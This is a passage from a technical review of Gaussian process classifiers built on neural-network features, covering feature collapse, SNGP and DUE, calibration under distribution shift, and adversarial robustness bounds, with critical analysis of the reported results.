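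Two noise-free targets, both equal to 1, show the effect. If their latent values have correlation ρ, the determinant of their covariance matrix at the best scale is (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). It falls from 0.33 at ρ = 0.5 to 0.005 at ρ = 0.99, so the marginal likelihood rises about eightfold when the network moves the two inputs together. If the targets are 1 and −1, the fraction is inverted, and moving the inputs apart raises the marginal likelihood. This objective doesn't depend on inputs outside the training set, so the network can map them onto either group.

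### The dispute over joint training

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) showed in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that training a deep kernel by maximising the marginal likelihood can overfit, sometimes worse than ordinary network training. The marginal likelihood is known for preventing overfitting, but this reputation comes from kernels with only a few hyperparameters, and in a deep kernel every network weight is a hyperparameter. They found that a fully Bayesian treatment, which also averages over the network's weights, can avoid the problem.

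*Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) repeats the criticism and adds that training on small random batches of data reduces the overfitting, which helps explain why deep kernels often work in practice. A published reply, *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025), notes several other ways to train a deep kernel, including training the network first and then freezing it.

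Freezing the network removes the incentive to shrink the determinant, since the marginal likelihood no longer affects the network. But feature collapse can still occur, because the network may already have learned to ignore whatever makes the new inputs unusual.

### Keeping distances through the network

The best-known remedy is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, developed at Google. They start from a worst-case argument. If nature may choose any class probabilities outside the region of the training data, the safest prediction is

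p(class) = q × p_in(class) + (1 − q) × 1/c,

where q is the probability that the input comes from the familiar region, p_in is the model's prediction there, and c is the number of classes. With two classes, a familiar-region prediction of 96% and q = 0.5, the answer is 73%. Such a prediction is cautious but not necessarily calibrated. A classifier still needs some estimate of q, and SNGP uses distance from the training data as a stand-in.

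That distance is meaningful only if the network roughly preserves distances between inputs. To do this, SNGP relies on residual blocks, which output x + g(x) for an input x. If g changes by at most α times as much as its input does, with α below 1, it can cancel only part of the distance between two inputs. The block's outputs are therefore between (1 − α) and (1 + α) times as far apart as its inputs.

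The whole method works like this:

1. After each training step, estimate how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. If the answer exceeds a chosen limit, scale the matrix down to the limit. This is spectral normalisation.
2. Replace the network's last layer with 1,024 random cosines of the features, whose weighted sums serve as the class scores. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, this approximates a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel.
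3. Train the network and these weights together in the usual way.
4. On the last pass through the data, compute a Laplace approximation to the posterior over the cosine weights.
5. For a new input, compute the mean and variance of each class score and average the class probabilities over them.

The guarantee in the first step weakens quickly with depth, because the factors multiply. These are the bounds for twelve residual blocks:

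| α | Smallest possible distance, relative to the inputs | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 0.000000000001 | 2,200 |

With α = 0.5, two inputs could end up 4,000 times closer together than they started, which is effectively feature collapse. A small α gives a useful guarantee, but each block then does little more than copy its input, so distances between features have the same faults as pixel distances. Liu and colleagues expect the two bounds together to favour distances that reflect meaning, because the upper bound limits how much meaningless pixel changes can alter the features. However, the theorem includes no criterion for which changes are meaningful.

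Van Amersfoort and colleagues built a similar model, DUE, which uses inducing points instead of random cosines. They set the limit on the weight matrices to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. A limit above 1 doesn't ensure that α stays below 1, so the theorem doesn't cover this network. They concede that their uncertainty comes without a guarantee and give another reason: some layers shrink the image and so cannot preserve distances.

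### How well the remedies worked

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and on artificially corrupted copies of its test images. They also tested each half of the method alone.

| Method (2020) | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0% | 72.9% | 0.023 | 0.153 | 4 |
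| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 72.5% | 0.025 | 0.178 | 5 |
| Gaussian process output only | 95.9% | 71.7% | 0.029 | 0.175 | 6 |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 74.6% | 0.018 | 0.090 | 6 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 96.6% | 77.9% | 0.010 | 0.087 | 38 |

A Gaussian process output layer on an unconstrained network was worse calibrated under corruption than the ordinary network, as expected if the features had collapsed. Calibration improved only when the Gaussian process layer and the constraint on the network were combined, as in SNGP. SNGP had nearly the same calibration error as the ensemble and took about a sixth of the computing time, although the ensemble was more accurate and had a better log loss. But SNGP's calibration error was still five times as large on the corrupted images as on the clean ones.

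The Gaussian process layer alone did help on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, where it lowered the calibration error under corruption from 0.239 to 0.166. SNGP's error was 0.117 and the ensemble's was 0.138.

Liu and colleagues also applied SNGP to BERT, an early language model. They trained it to recognise which of 150 services a user was asking for, then mixed in sentences that fitted none of them. SNGP had a calibration error of 0.014, against 0.024 for the ordinary model and 0.013 for an ensemble of ten. With the Gaussian process layer alone, the error was 0.075. BERT is tiny by today's standards and was only classifying sentences, so this is weak evidence about current language models that write text.

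A year later, van Amersfoort and colleagues compared methods on a different task, which was to use a model's uncertainty to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from photographs of house numbers. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method (2021) | Accuracy | AUROC | Relative running time |
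|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.2% | 0.932 | 1 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 1 |
| DUE | 95.6% | 0.958 | 1 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.6% | 0.967 | 5 |

Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predictive probabilities. In their results, SNGP's lead over the ordinary network is smaller than the standard error of the difference. Liu and colleagues had reported a large lead on the same two image sets, but they used a different uncertainty score, which they chose because it suits distance-aware models.

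An older deep kernel method had an AUROC of 0.498 without the distance constraints, no better than guessing, and 0.959 with them. A second method rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The constraints may not account for all of the improvement, because the unconstrained versions also used a network without residual connections. The ordinary network in the table, which has residual connections but no spectral normalisation, already scored 0.932.

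They also found a weakness in SNGP's random cosines. Their number is fixed, so, as with the relevance vector machine, enough data will determine their weights precisely and narrow the error bars everywhere, including where there are no data. In a one-dimensional regression example, SNGP's error bars in a gap between the training points were wide with 1,000 examples and very narrow with a million, while DUE's stayed about the same.

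The effect should be slower in a confident classifier. Under the Laplace approximation, a training image with predicted probability p adds information in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an undecided prediction and about 0.01 for one at 99%. The effect is still undesirable in a quantity meant to signal missing data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the longer account of SNGP, says the aim was to find a simple and practical baseline, not to approximate the exact Gaussian process closely.

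*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still counts SNGP among the strongest single-model methods and says that its calibration matches an ensemble's. However, the review notes that separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions, and that SNGP captures none of this variation because it has a single set of features and models uncertainty only in the last layer. If those features miss something, every latent function in the average misses it too.

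### Detecting unfamiliar images

Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, used a Gaussian process to decide whether to trust a network's prediction. They took 32 features from inside a trained network and fitted one process per class by regression, with the network's class scores as targets. The method classifies a new image as unfamiliar if the predicted distribution of its score differs too much from those of held-out images in the class that the network assigned. Setting the threshold requires only familiar images, which matters because engineers rarely have a representative sample of unfamiliar ones.

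The method worked well when the network was trained on handwritten digits. At a threshold that accepted about 95% of new digits, it flagged 76% of clothing pictures and nearly all images from three other collections. The best competing method flagged 61% of the clothing pictures.

The results were much weaker with a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The method flagged only 18% to 51% of the images from six unfamiliar collections. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the variety within each class of real objects, and their plots show some overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images.

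ODIN, a detector based on the network's adjusted output probabilities, flagged more images than the method did in all six collections (between 31% and 58%), although the paper describes the two as comparable. A detector based on distances from the class averages flagged 11% to 87%, but it had the advantage of using unfamiliar examples to set its threshold. Two others flagged under 1%, with AUROCs between 0.02 and 0.17. Scores that far below 0.5 mean that those detectors separated familiar and unfamiliar images well but in the wrong direction, which makes comparisons with them hard to interpret.

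Each AUROC reported for the Gaussian process, from 0.56 to 0.73, equals the average of two rates at a single threshold: the share of familiar images accepted and the share of unfamiliar images flagged. For a collection of textures, for example, these are 94.6% and 41.7%, which average to the reported 0.68. A true AUROC covers all thresholds and would probably be higher. The AUROCs reported for the competing methods don't follow this pattern, so it is fairer to compare the methods by the share of unfamiliar images flagged.

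Chen and colleagues also prove that their method will flag any image whose features are far enough from those of the training images in its assigned class. The theorem doesn't cover feature collapse, where an unfamiliar image has familiar features. The required distance depends on how clustered the training features are, and it can be large. With plausible values (1,000 training images, a smallest kernel eigenvalue of 0.001 and the theorem's remaining constant set to 1), the guarantee begins only when the correlation with every training image has dropped to about 0.001.

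### Tissue images from a new hospital

The study by Zheng and colleagues looks like the best recent evidence that a Gaussian process on features stays calibrated under shift. They trained on 302,000 images from three hospitals and tested on 85,000 from a hospital not in the training data. Their classifier samples from the posterior, and they compared it mainly with SVGP on the same Phikon features. They also compared it with a small neural network on those features and a U-Net, a medical imaging network that works directly on the pixels.

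| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Share of tumours missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, posterior sampling | 97.3% | 0.021 | 0.183 | 3.1% |
| Gaussian process, SVGP | 84.8% | 0.173 | 0.323 | 30.4% |
| Small network on the same features | 81.1% | 0.189 | 1.402 | 37.7% |
| U-Net | 81.7% | 0.092 | 0.505 | 21.7% |

Posterior sampling appeared to reduce the calibration error by 88%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that SVGP's posterior is too narrow, but they warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the inference method. SVGP learned its kernel settings and the positions of its 512 inducing points during training, while their classifier had a fixed signal variance, a length-scale set in advance and 200 inducing points.

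The other results suggest that this caveat is very important. SVGP ranked tumour above normal tissue almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994 against 0.992 for posterior sampling, but its cut-off was wrong. Roschewitz and colleagues, who used the same collection, list its classes as balanced. If half the test images contain tumours, missing 30.4% of them produces an error rate of 15.2%, which is SVGP's entire error rate. SVGP's latent values for the new hospital were shifted towards "normal", and it raised hardly any false alarms.

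With two classes and a Gaussian posterior, the latent variance doesn't affect which class is more probable, so a posterior that is too narrow can't explain that shift. Most of the 12.5-percentage-point gap in accuracy must come from different latent means. A new cut-off would have closed much of the gap. If the scores of each class followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.994 would allow an accuracy of about 96%. Finding that cut-off would require some labelled images from the new hospital.

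The calibration errors are also hard to compare directly, because a classifier that is always 100% certain has an ECE equal to its error rate. For the small network, both are 0.189, which is consistent with near-total certainty, as is its very high log loss. SVGP's ECE of 0.173 is larger than its error rate of 0.152, so some of its predictions must have been too cautious. Posterior sampling had an ECE of 0.021, but complete certainty at the same accuracy would have given 0.027, so most of its advantage in ECE comes from making fewer mistakes.

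Assigning every prediction a confidence of 97.3%, the sampled classifier's accuracy, would give a log loss of 0.124. The classifier's own probabilities scored 0.183, which is worse, although their squared error was slightly better than the constant's (0.024 against 0.026). For SVGP, a constant confidence equal to its accuracy would give a log loss of 0.426, and its own probabilities did better, at 0.323. The sampled classifier is clearly the better one to use at the new hospital, but there is little evidence that its confidence was lower for the predictions more likely to be wrong.

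### What a median length-scale does

Zheng and colleagues set the length-scale to the median distance between pairs of training images, about 54 in feature space for the hospital data. This is a common rule of thumb, and DUE starts from the mean distance before adjusting it. However, unfamiliar inputs can then remain correlated with the training images. The squared-exponential correlation is 0.61 at one length-scale and 0.14 at two, so half of all pairs of training images have a correlation of 0.61 or more, and a new image at twice the median distance from them still has a correlation of 0.14.

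How unusual must an image be to escape their influence? Suppose the training features scatter around a centre with an average squared distance of V. Two randomly chosen training images are then √(2V) apart, which is roughly the length-scale. A new image r times as far from the centre as a typical training image, in an unrelated direction, has a squared distance of (r² + 1)V from a typical training image. Its correlation with that image is

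exp(−(r² + 1)/4).

In the last column of the table, we assume that the latent value at one such training image is known to be 3, which the logistic function converts to a 95% probability of class 1. The signal variance is 1, as in the study.

| r | Distance in length-scales | Correlation | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
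| 4 | 2.9 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

An image twice as far from the centre as the training images would be very unusual, yet a single training image at a typical distance still moves its prediction to 68%. The real data has 300,000 training images, and the nearest will usually be closer than the median, so the effect can be stronger, though it partly cancels if the nearby images belong to both classes. In principle, predictions still revert to 50% far from the training data, but many networks never produce features far enough away for this to matter.

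A shorter length-scale has drawbacks too. At a third of the median distance, two typical training images would have a correlation of only 0.01, so the classifier would learn little about one from the other. It would also need many more inducing points. When Zheng and colleagues tried a length-scale of 25, about half the median, their approximation with 200 inducing points lost 48% of the prior variance at the training images, compared with 11% at the median. The calibration error was 0.050 at both length-scales, but the comparison didn't involve a change of hospital, so it couldn't show whether the shorter length-scale makes the classifier less confident on unfamiliar images.

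The new hospital's images may not have tested this either, since the 97.3% accuracy on them suggests they were still close to the training images in Phikon's feature space.

### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested a harder shift on satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy*. They fitted simple classifiers to the features of 16 frozen networks, half of them pretrained on such images, using four data sets with 10 to 45 classes. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy dropped from 84% to 15%.

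The ordinary linear classifiers' confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell sharply. Replacing them with SVGP roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud, at similar accuracy. On clean images, however, it raised the calibration error from 0.036 to 0.108.

Halving the linear classifiers' calibration error would still leave them very overconfident under the heaviest cloud. Their average ECE there was about 0.50, nearly all of it from overconfidence, so they were about 65% confident on average but right only 15% of the time. Half that error would leave their confidence at about 40%, while a classifier that had returned to its prior would have a confidence between 2% and 10%, depending on the number of classes.

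Lehmann and colleagues first tried a Matérn kernel, which decays with distance, but the fits were unstable for several networks. They switched to a linear kernel, which does not return predictions to even probabilities far from the data. Their result is therefore evidence about averaging over linear functions of the features, and it remains unclear how a decaying kernel would have done. Some of the improvement may also come from SVGP being less confident everywhere, which would help explain the worse calibration on clean images.

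The features were part of the problem. Lehmann and colleagues measured how much cloud, noise and blur rearranged the images in feature space, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the arrangement is unchanged. The score averaged about 0.82 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.61 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. In the first group, 14% of images had features that moved a lot while the classifier was wrong but still over 90% confident, compared with 6% in the second. This looks similar to feature collapse, with the features losing the information needed for the task but keeping their familiar layout. The evidence is a correlation across a small number of networks, and one of them, Panopticon, kept its layout but was still the least overconfident.

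### Ensembles and temperature scaling

Lehmann and colleagues also tested two remedies that take less compute. One, temperature scaling, divides all the class scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. With two classes, a score difference of 4 means a confidence of 98%, and dividing it by 2 lowers that to 88%. The held-out images were clean, and the classifiers were already nearly calibrated on them, so there was little to correct. Under moderately heavy cloud, temperature scaling changed the average calibration error of the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images from 0.400 to 0.403.

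Ensembles of five linear classifiers did slightly better. Under the heaviest cloud they lowered the calibration error by about 0.03 on average, far less than SVGP did, and for some networks they raised it. But all five members used the same frozen features, so they could differ only in the last layer. The ensemble that matched SNGP on corrupted photographs had ten complete networks, each with its own features.

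Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of complete networks improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, whichever other correction was applied. Ensembles of large pretrained models fine-tuned on the task gave the best results when each member was calibrated before averaging. For a single network, adding a few unrelated images (photographs of textures) to the recalibration data helped most.

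They tested no Gaussian processes, and Zheng and colleagues tested neither ensembles nor temperature scaling, although both groups used the same collection of tissue images. It would be fairly easy to compare all three methods directly on those images, using the same features and choosing the cut-off in the same way for each method.

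## Can inputs be built to make a Gaussian process classifier confidently wrong?

Unlike the clouds and the new hospital in the previous experiments, an adversarial example is an input built to be misclassified. It is usually made by slightly changing an input that the classifier gets right, and the change can be too small for a person to notice.

Average accuracy summarizes performance under natural shift reasonably well, but an attacker needs only one failure. If one in a million small changes to an image alters the predicted class, a test with random changes will probably miss it, while a deliberate search may find it. The altered image can lie close to the training data, where the latent variance is low.

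Some of these errors do little harm. A self-driving car that is only 55% confident that a traffic light is green should stop, as Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*. They worry more about an attack that turns 99% confidence that the light is red into 99% confidence that it is green.

### What distance can reveal

With a probit likelihood, the predictive probability is Φ(μ / √(1 + v)), where μ is the latent mean and v is the latent variance at the new input. The variance depends on where that input lies relative to the training inputs, not on how it was produced.

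Suppose a Gaussian process classifier with a squared-exponential kernel and a signal variance of 9 has two training inputs, two length-scales apart. The latent value is known almost exactly at both inputs, and is 3 at the first and −3 at the second. An attacker starts from the first input and moves along the line through both.

| Move, in length-scales | Latent mean | Latent variance | Probability of the original class |
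|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 2 away from the other class | 0.5 | 8.8 | 0.56 |
| 1 towards the other class | 0 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 towards the other class | −1.9 | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| 2 towards the other class | −3.0 | 0 | 0.001 |

Moving an input two length-scales away from the other class makes the prediction uncertain, but moving it the same distance towards that class makes the prediction confident, with no latent variance. Under this kernel, the latent mean returns to zero away from the data, so high confidence requires nearby training points. An attack that causes a confident error will therefore usually produce a low variance as well. Smith and colleagues give much the same reason for leaving the variance out of their analysis.

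The input at the end of the path is an adversarial example only if a person would still assign it to the original class. This can happen with images because small changes to many pixels add up to a large distance. A distance of 2, spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, changes each pixel by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the length-scale is much longer than 1, moving that distance affects the prediction less. But when the Gaussian process works on neural-network features, the network can turn a faint change in the pixels into a large change in the features.

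### Attacks on a Gaussian process output layer

Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) report the most encouraging results in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*. They replaced the last layer of image-recognition networks with a Gaussian process, mostly with a squared-exponential kernel, and trained the two parts together. They tested two attacks that were standard at the time. One changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction locally increases the network's loss. The other searches for the smallest overall change that alters the predicted class.

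The error rate under the one-step attack on handwritten digits rose much more slowly with the Gaussian process layer than without it. Bradshaw and colleagues also tested images built to fool the ordinary network. As the changes to these images grew, the entropy of the Gaussian process's predictions rose towards its maximum, as it should for inputs that move away from all the training data. However, a deeper ordinary network did about as well on those images in error rate and log score.

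The table shows the results of running the search for the smallest change against each model on 1,000 images. The typical probabilities are converted from the paper's average log scores.

| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks, ordinary network | 0 | 0 |
| Failed attacks, Gaussian process layer | 381 | 207 |
| Typical probability of the true class after a successful attack, ordinary network | 0.49 | 0.45 |
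| The same, Gaussian process layer | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The successful attacks left both models highly uncertain. A search for the smallest change stops just beyond the class boundary, where almost any classifier is uncertain, so this experiment provides little evidence about confident errors.

The failures are also hard to interpret because Bradshaw and colleagues used the attack's default settings, and they warn that a better-tuned version might succeed more often. They suggest that simple attacks struggle with a curved latent function because the direction that lowers the probability of the current class fastest may lead away from the training data rather than towards another class. On the photographs, the one-step attack needed much smaller changes than on the digits, and they describe both models as very fragile.

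The digit classifier with a Gaussian process layer did get a better log score than the ordinary network under natural shift. On photographs of house numbers, the ordinary network was right 30% of the time with an average log score of −4.69, while the one with the Gaussian process layer was right 28% of the time and scored −2.15. Assigning 10% probability to each digit would score −2.30. Part of the difference may come from the layer's squashing function, which never gives a class a probability below about 0.01% and so limits the penalty for any single error.

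### Confident errors with low uncertainty

In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) looked for altered inputs that a Gaussian process classifier would get wrong with about 95% confidence, while its uncertainty was no higher than for the original inputs. They used five two-class tasks (spam filtering, two pairs of digits and two pairs of clothing items) and trained each classifier on only 750 examples.

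The reported success rate is 100%, although the confidence often fell just short of the target, at about 94.8%. Nearly all the altered images shown in the paper still look like the originals. The spam examples needed very small changes, but getting trousers classified as ankle boots, or the reverse, needed large ones.

Attacks that also had to keep the uncertainty low needed almost no extra change to the input. For 3s and 8s, the average change per feature was 0.030 with this requirement and 0.029 without it. We would expect this if confident errors occur near training points of the wrong class, where the latent variance is low anyway.

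Many of the same inputs also fooled Bayesian neural networks, which had not been used to build them. These networks often had high confidence and low uncertainty when they were wrong. Grosse and colleagues conclude that confidence and uncertainty cannot be used as a defence. Smith and colleagues, a team that includes Grosse, cite the work for a milder finding, that uncertainty can help to detect off-the-shelf attacks. Both can be true, because an attack designed to keep uncertainty low can evade a check that catches off-the-shelf attacks.

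The 2018 findings are also compatible with the 2017 results. Bradshaw and colleagues tested whether two particular attacks could change the predicted class, while Grosse and colleagues tested whether a confident error existed at all. Bradshaw's classifier used features learned from tens of thousands of images, and Grosse's used 750 examples directly. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated either experiment with current attacks. A stronger attack could overturn the 2017 finding of resistance, but the errors found in 2018 would remain.

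### Bounding the probability over a region

A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. For a proof, one has to bound the classifier's output over every input the attacker could choose. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, do this for a region around a test input, such as all images in which certain pixels differ from the original by at most a fixed amount. Their method finds the lowest and highest predictive probability in the region, to any chosen precision:

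1. Compute lower and upper bounds on the latent mean and the latent variance over the region.
2. Combine them in the least favourable way to get bounds on the predictive probability.
3. Evaluate the classifier at some actual points in the region, to see how close it comes to those bounds.
4. If the gap is still too large, split the region in two and repeat.

Suppose the original input belongs to class 1, and the first step bounds the latent mean between −0.2 and 2.5 and the variance between 0.5 and 3. With the probit, the probability of class 1 is then at least Φ(−0.2 / √1.5), or 44%, so the predicted class might still change within the region. Splitting the region in two tightens the bounds. If the mean is at least 0.6 and the variance at most 2 in one half, the probability there is at least Φ(0.6 / √3), or 64%. If the mean is at least 0.3 and the variance at most 3 in the other half, the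 probability there is at least 56%. Both bounds are above 50%, so the region contains no adversarial example. If the method had evaluated a point with a probability below 50%, that point would have been an adversarial example.

Blaas and colleagues compared their method with a gradient-based attack on four test inputs. The attack failed on a point from an artificial data set and on two digit images, although adversarial examples existed for all three. For the digits, it failed even when the selected pixels could take any value. Near the artificial test point, the gradient pointed away from the class boundary, a weakness that Bradshaw and colleagues had suspected in their own attack. The attack worked on the spam test input, around which the classifier was almost linear.

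The proofs cover only small problems. The two-class classifiers had 1,000 training points, and in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the number of features the attacker may change. In tests with up to ten pixels, each allowed to change by a quarter of its range, the average time rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds once more than seven pixels could change. With changes of only an eighth, ten pixels still took a few seconds. The digit images had 196 pixels, so a guarantee for changes to the whole image was infeasible.

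Blaas and colleagues also measured how much the probability could vary within a region around each of 50 test inputs from each data set. On the artificial data and the digits, it varied about a fifth as much with expectation propagation as with the Laplace approximation. On spam the difference was smaller. They conclude that a more accurate posterior makes the classifier more robust. But part of the effect may come from confidence alone, because the squashing function is flatter where its output is near 0 or 1. If μ / √(1 + v) falls by 0.5, a probability of 99.9% drops by half a percentage point, while one of 84% drops by 15 points. Laplace tends to give probabilities closer to 50%, so its predictions would vary more even if an attacker could move the latent values by the same amount under both methods.

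The same group repeated and extended this work in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021). The earlier formulas covered only the probit and the squared-exponential kernel. The group added the logistic function, other sufficiently smooth kernels, sparse approximations and tests on a set of clothing images. Expectation propagation was again more robust than Laplace. Robustness also increased with more rounds of fitting the kernel settings and, for sparse classifiers with a fixed number of inducing points, generally increased with more training data.

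### Bounding the effect of a few features

Smith and colleagues consider an attacker who can change only a few features, but can change each by any amount within its allowed range, like someone who puts stickers on a road sign. Their guarantee covers every possible input, not just those near one test point.

When the latent mean is a weighted sum of squared-exponential bumps, one for each training or inducing point, an algorithm can compute a limit on how much the sum can change when a single feature changes. To find this limit for each feature, it divides the input space into slices and adds up the worst case for every bump. Adding the largest limits together then shows how many features an attacker must change to turn a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other. A prediction counts as confident here if its latent mean is below the 5th or above the 95th percentile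 of the latent means at the training points.

In a small example with three features, those percentiles were 3.97 apart. The algorithm showed that changing any two features could move the latent mean by at most 3.94, so an attacker would have to change all three to cover that gap. The largest shift in a million trial changes to two features was 3.49, so the true maximum lies between 3.49 and 3.94.

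The length-scale affects this guarantee in a complicated way. The table gives results for distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s with 1,000 training images, four inducing points and 475 pixels. The last column converts the thresholds to a confidence with the logistic function, assuming they are symmetric around zero and ignoring the latent variance.

| Length-scale | Accuracy | Pixels an attacker must change | Distance between thresholds | Confidence at the thresholds |
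|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90.5% | at least 15 | 12.5 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 100% | at least 76 | 4.9 | 92% |
| 21.5 | 100% | at least 44 | 3.5 | 85% |
| 46.4 | 99% | at least 58 | 2.5 | 78% |

A longer length-scale flattens the latent function, so each pixel has less influence. It also brings the thresholds closer together, so the attacker has less distance to cover between them and the resulting error is less confident. Smith and colleagues found that smoother classifiers were more robust on most of their data sets, though very short length-scales also helped on a set of banknote measurements. However, a long length-scale also keeps the classifier confident farther from its training data, so the setting that best resists small changes may work poorly for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

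Using fewer inducing points strengthened the guarantee but reduced accuracy. On small images of 3s and 5s, a classifier with two inducing points was 78% accurate, and an attacker had to change at least three pixels to fool it. With five inducing points, accuracy rose above 90%, but the guaranteed minimum fell to two pixels. Adding inducing points makes the latent function steeper, but it also loosens the calculated limit, so the weaker guarantee does not prove that the more accurate classifier is easier to fool.

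For one classifier with fitted kernel settings, a standard attack could not reach the confidence threshold because it often moved images away from the training data, where the latent mean returns towards zero. A version adapted to the classifier reached the threshold by changing five pixels. At least three pixels are guaranteed to be necessary, so the minimum is three, four or five.

On spam data, the algorithm could not guarantee that either the Gaussian process classifier or logistic regression would withstand a change to even one feature, although both were over 85% accurate. Grosse and colleagues also needed some of their smallest changes on spam, and the simple attack that Blaas and colleagues tested worked on it. Smith and colleagues suspect that some kinds of data are hard to protect whichever classifier is used.

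In the journal version of the paper, published under the same title, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023) describe the bound as arguably still quite loose. It applies to binary classification with the Laplace approximation and kernels that depend only on distance, and they used at most about 30 inducing points. The bound ignores the latent variance but remains valid, because averaging over that variance only moves predictions closer to 50%.

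### From small classifiers to network features

Both kinds of guarantee apply to changes in the Gaussian process's own inputs. If those inputs are neural-network features and the attacker changes pixels, a proof must also bound how far the features can move. Distance-preserving networks such as SNGP have such a bound, but it can be very loose in a deep network.

Some newer work seeks guarantees for pretrained features, but with other classifiers. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) models the features as a mixture of Gaussian clusters, which is a distribution over inputs rather than over functions. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) studies attacks on uncertainty in neural networks trained to resist adversarial examples, but covers only the uncertainty due to overlapping classes,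 because those networks have nothing that corresponds to latent variance. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes resistance to small adversarial changes in large modern systems in general as "far from reach", and the theory for provable guarantees as even further behind.
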